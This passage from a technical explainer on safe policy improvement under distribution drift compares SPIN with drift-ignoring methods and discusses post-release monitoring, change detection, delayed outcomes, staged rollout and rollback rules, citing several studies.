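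Chandak and colleagues compared SPIN with a similar algorithm that ignores drift. They ran both in a simulated recommender system where users' interests vary with the seasons, using four speeds of drift and δ = 0.05.

| Speed of drift | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety violations, SPIN | 0% | 4.7% | 6.4% | 6.6% |
| Safety violations, ignoring drift | 0% | 19.8% | 15.3% | 11.9% |
| Improvement, SPIN | 0.62 | 0.28 | 0.21 | 0.18 |
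| Improvement, ignoring drift | 0.85 | 0.12 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

Ignoring drift was most dangerous when the drift was slow. Fast drift makes past returns vary so much that the confidence intervals widen and the algorithm keeps the baseline policy. Under slow drift, the intervals stay narrow, so the algorithm adopts policies that are about to become worse.

SPIN's violation rate went slightly above 5%. This is consistent with its guarantee, which holds only as the number of episodes grows without limit. In a diabetes simulation that partly broke the smoothness assumption, SPIN still kept violations near 5%. Users can check how well the curve fits past data, but a good fit doesn't rule out a later jump, such as when a sensor is replaced.

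Shimizu, Narita and colleagues (2025), in *Off-Policy Evaluation and Learning for the Future under Non-Stationarity*, criticise extending a trend in this way, because a simple curve fitted to past periods often predicts the future badly. Their method relies on patterns that repeat. To predict a policy's return next Saturday, for example, it reweights the records from past Saturdays and uses a regression model to correct for other changes. If each day of the week has equally many records, the reweighting uses a seventh of the data. The method covers tasks with one decision per episode and aims for an accurate estimate, not a lower bound with a stated confidence.

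### Monitoring and reverting after release

After release, the user can measure the new policy's returns directly, without importance weights or assumptions about how doctors chose past treatments. If the returns are too low, the user can go back to the baseline.

Small shortfalls take many episodes to detect. If the threshold is 0.60 and returns average 0.50, a test based on Hoeffding's inequality needs about 150 episodes to show at δ = 0.05 that the policy falls short. If they average 0.58, it needs about 3,750. These figures are for a single planned check, and checking continuously takes somewhat more data.

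Checking continuously without correcting for the repeated checks produces many false alarms. *Who Drifted* (2026), a study of systems in which one language model grades another's answers, tested a common method that compares recent scores with a reference level after every observation. At a nominal error rate of 5%, the method raised false alarms on 75% of the streams without drift in one dataset and 67% in another. Tests based on betting, like the confidence sequences described earlier, kept false alarms within the chosen limit.

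A monitor can raise an alarm sooner if it uses the rewards within each episode. Greenberg and Mannor (2020), in *Detecting Rewards Deterioration in Episodic Reinforcement Learning*, first record a trained agent's normal rewards and how rewards at different points in an episode vary together. Their test then gives more weight to the more informative parts of the episode, and it can raise an alarm before the episode ends. In simulated control tasks, it detected deterioration faster and more often than three alternatives, sometimes by orders of magnitude. They used up to 10,000 reference episodes, though 300 gave reasonable results with a simulated running robot. A policy that has passed only an off-policy test has no such record at release, so at first the user can only compare its returns with J₀.

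Outcomes may also arrive late. If the return depends on survival after 90 days and ten patients start treatment each day, 900 patients will have started before the first outcome is known. The hospital could limit this exposure by releasing the new policy gradually, starting with a tenth of patients, chosen at random, and keeping the rest on the baseline. Comparing the two groups also shows whether the new policy is causing the poor outcomes or the environment has become worse for both groups, in which case reverting to the baseline won't help.

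*Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues, 2026) used 13 data streams to test automatic rules for whether to retrain a model, alert a person, or return to the previous model when performance dropped. Each retrained model first went through a two-stage trial release. The systems made predictions rather than sequences of decisions, but they faced the same problems of drift, late outcomes and corrupted inputs.

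This combination did worse than simpler rules in some cases, although the researchers had expected it to do at least as well everywhere. When the penalty for retraining was small, rules that retrained often did better. When the penalty was larger, the combination beat three simple rules at once on four streams, but only within a limited range of penalties. On the stream designed to show the value of going back after data corruption, the system went back but still scored lower than rules that retrained. When retraining carried the same penalty as one wrong prediction, removing the trial release, and with it the option to go back, improved the score on 11 of the 13 streams.

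The score was the number of correct predictions minus a penalty for the system's actions, so a temporary collapse counted no more than the same number of errors spread over months. For a user who needs return to stay above a floor, these scores understate the value of reverting quickly. Reverting works only if the baseline is ready for use and staff still know how to run it, and even then it protects only future patients.
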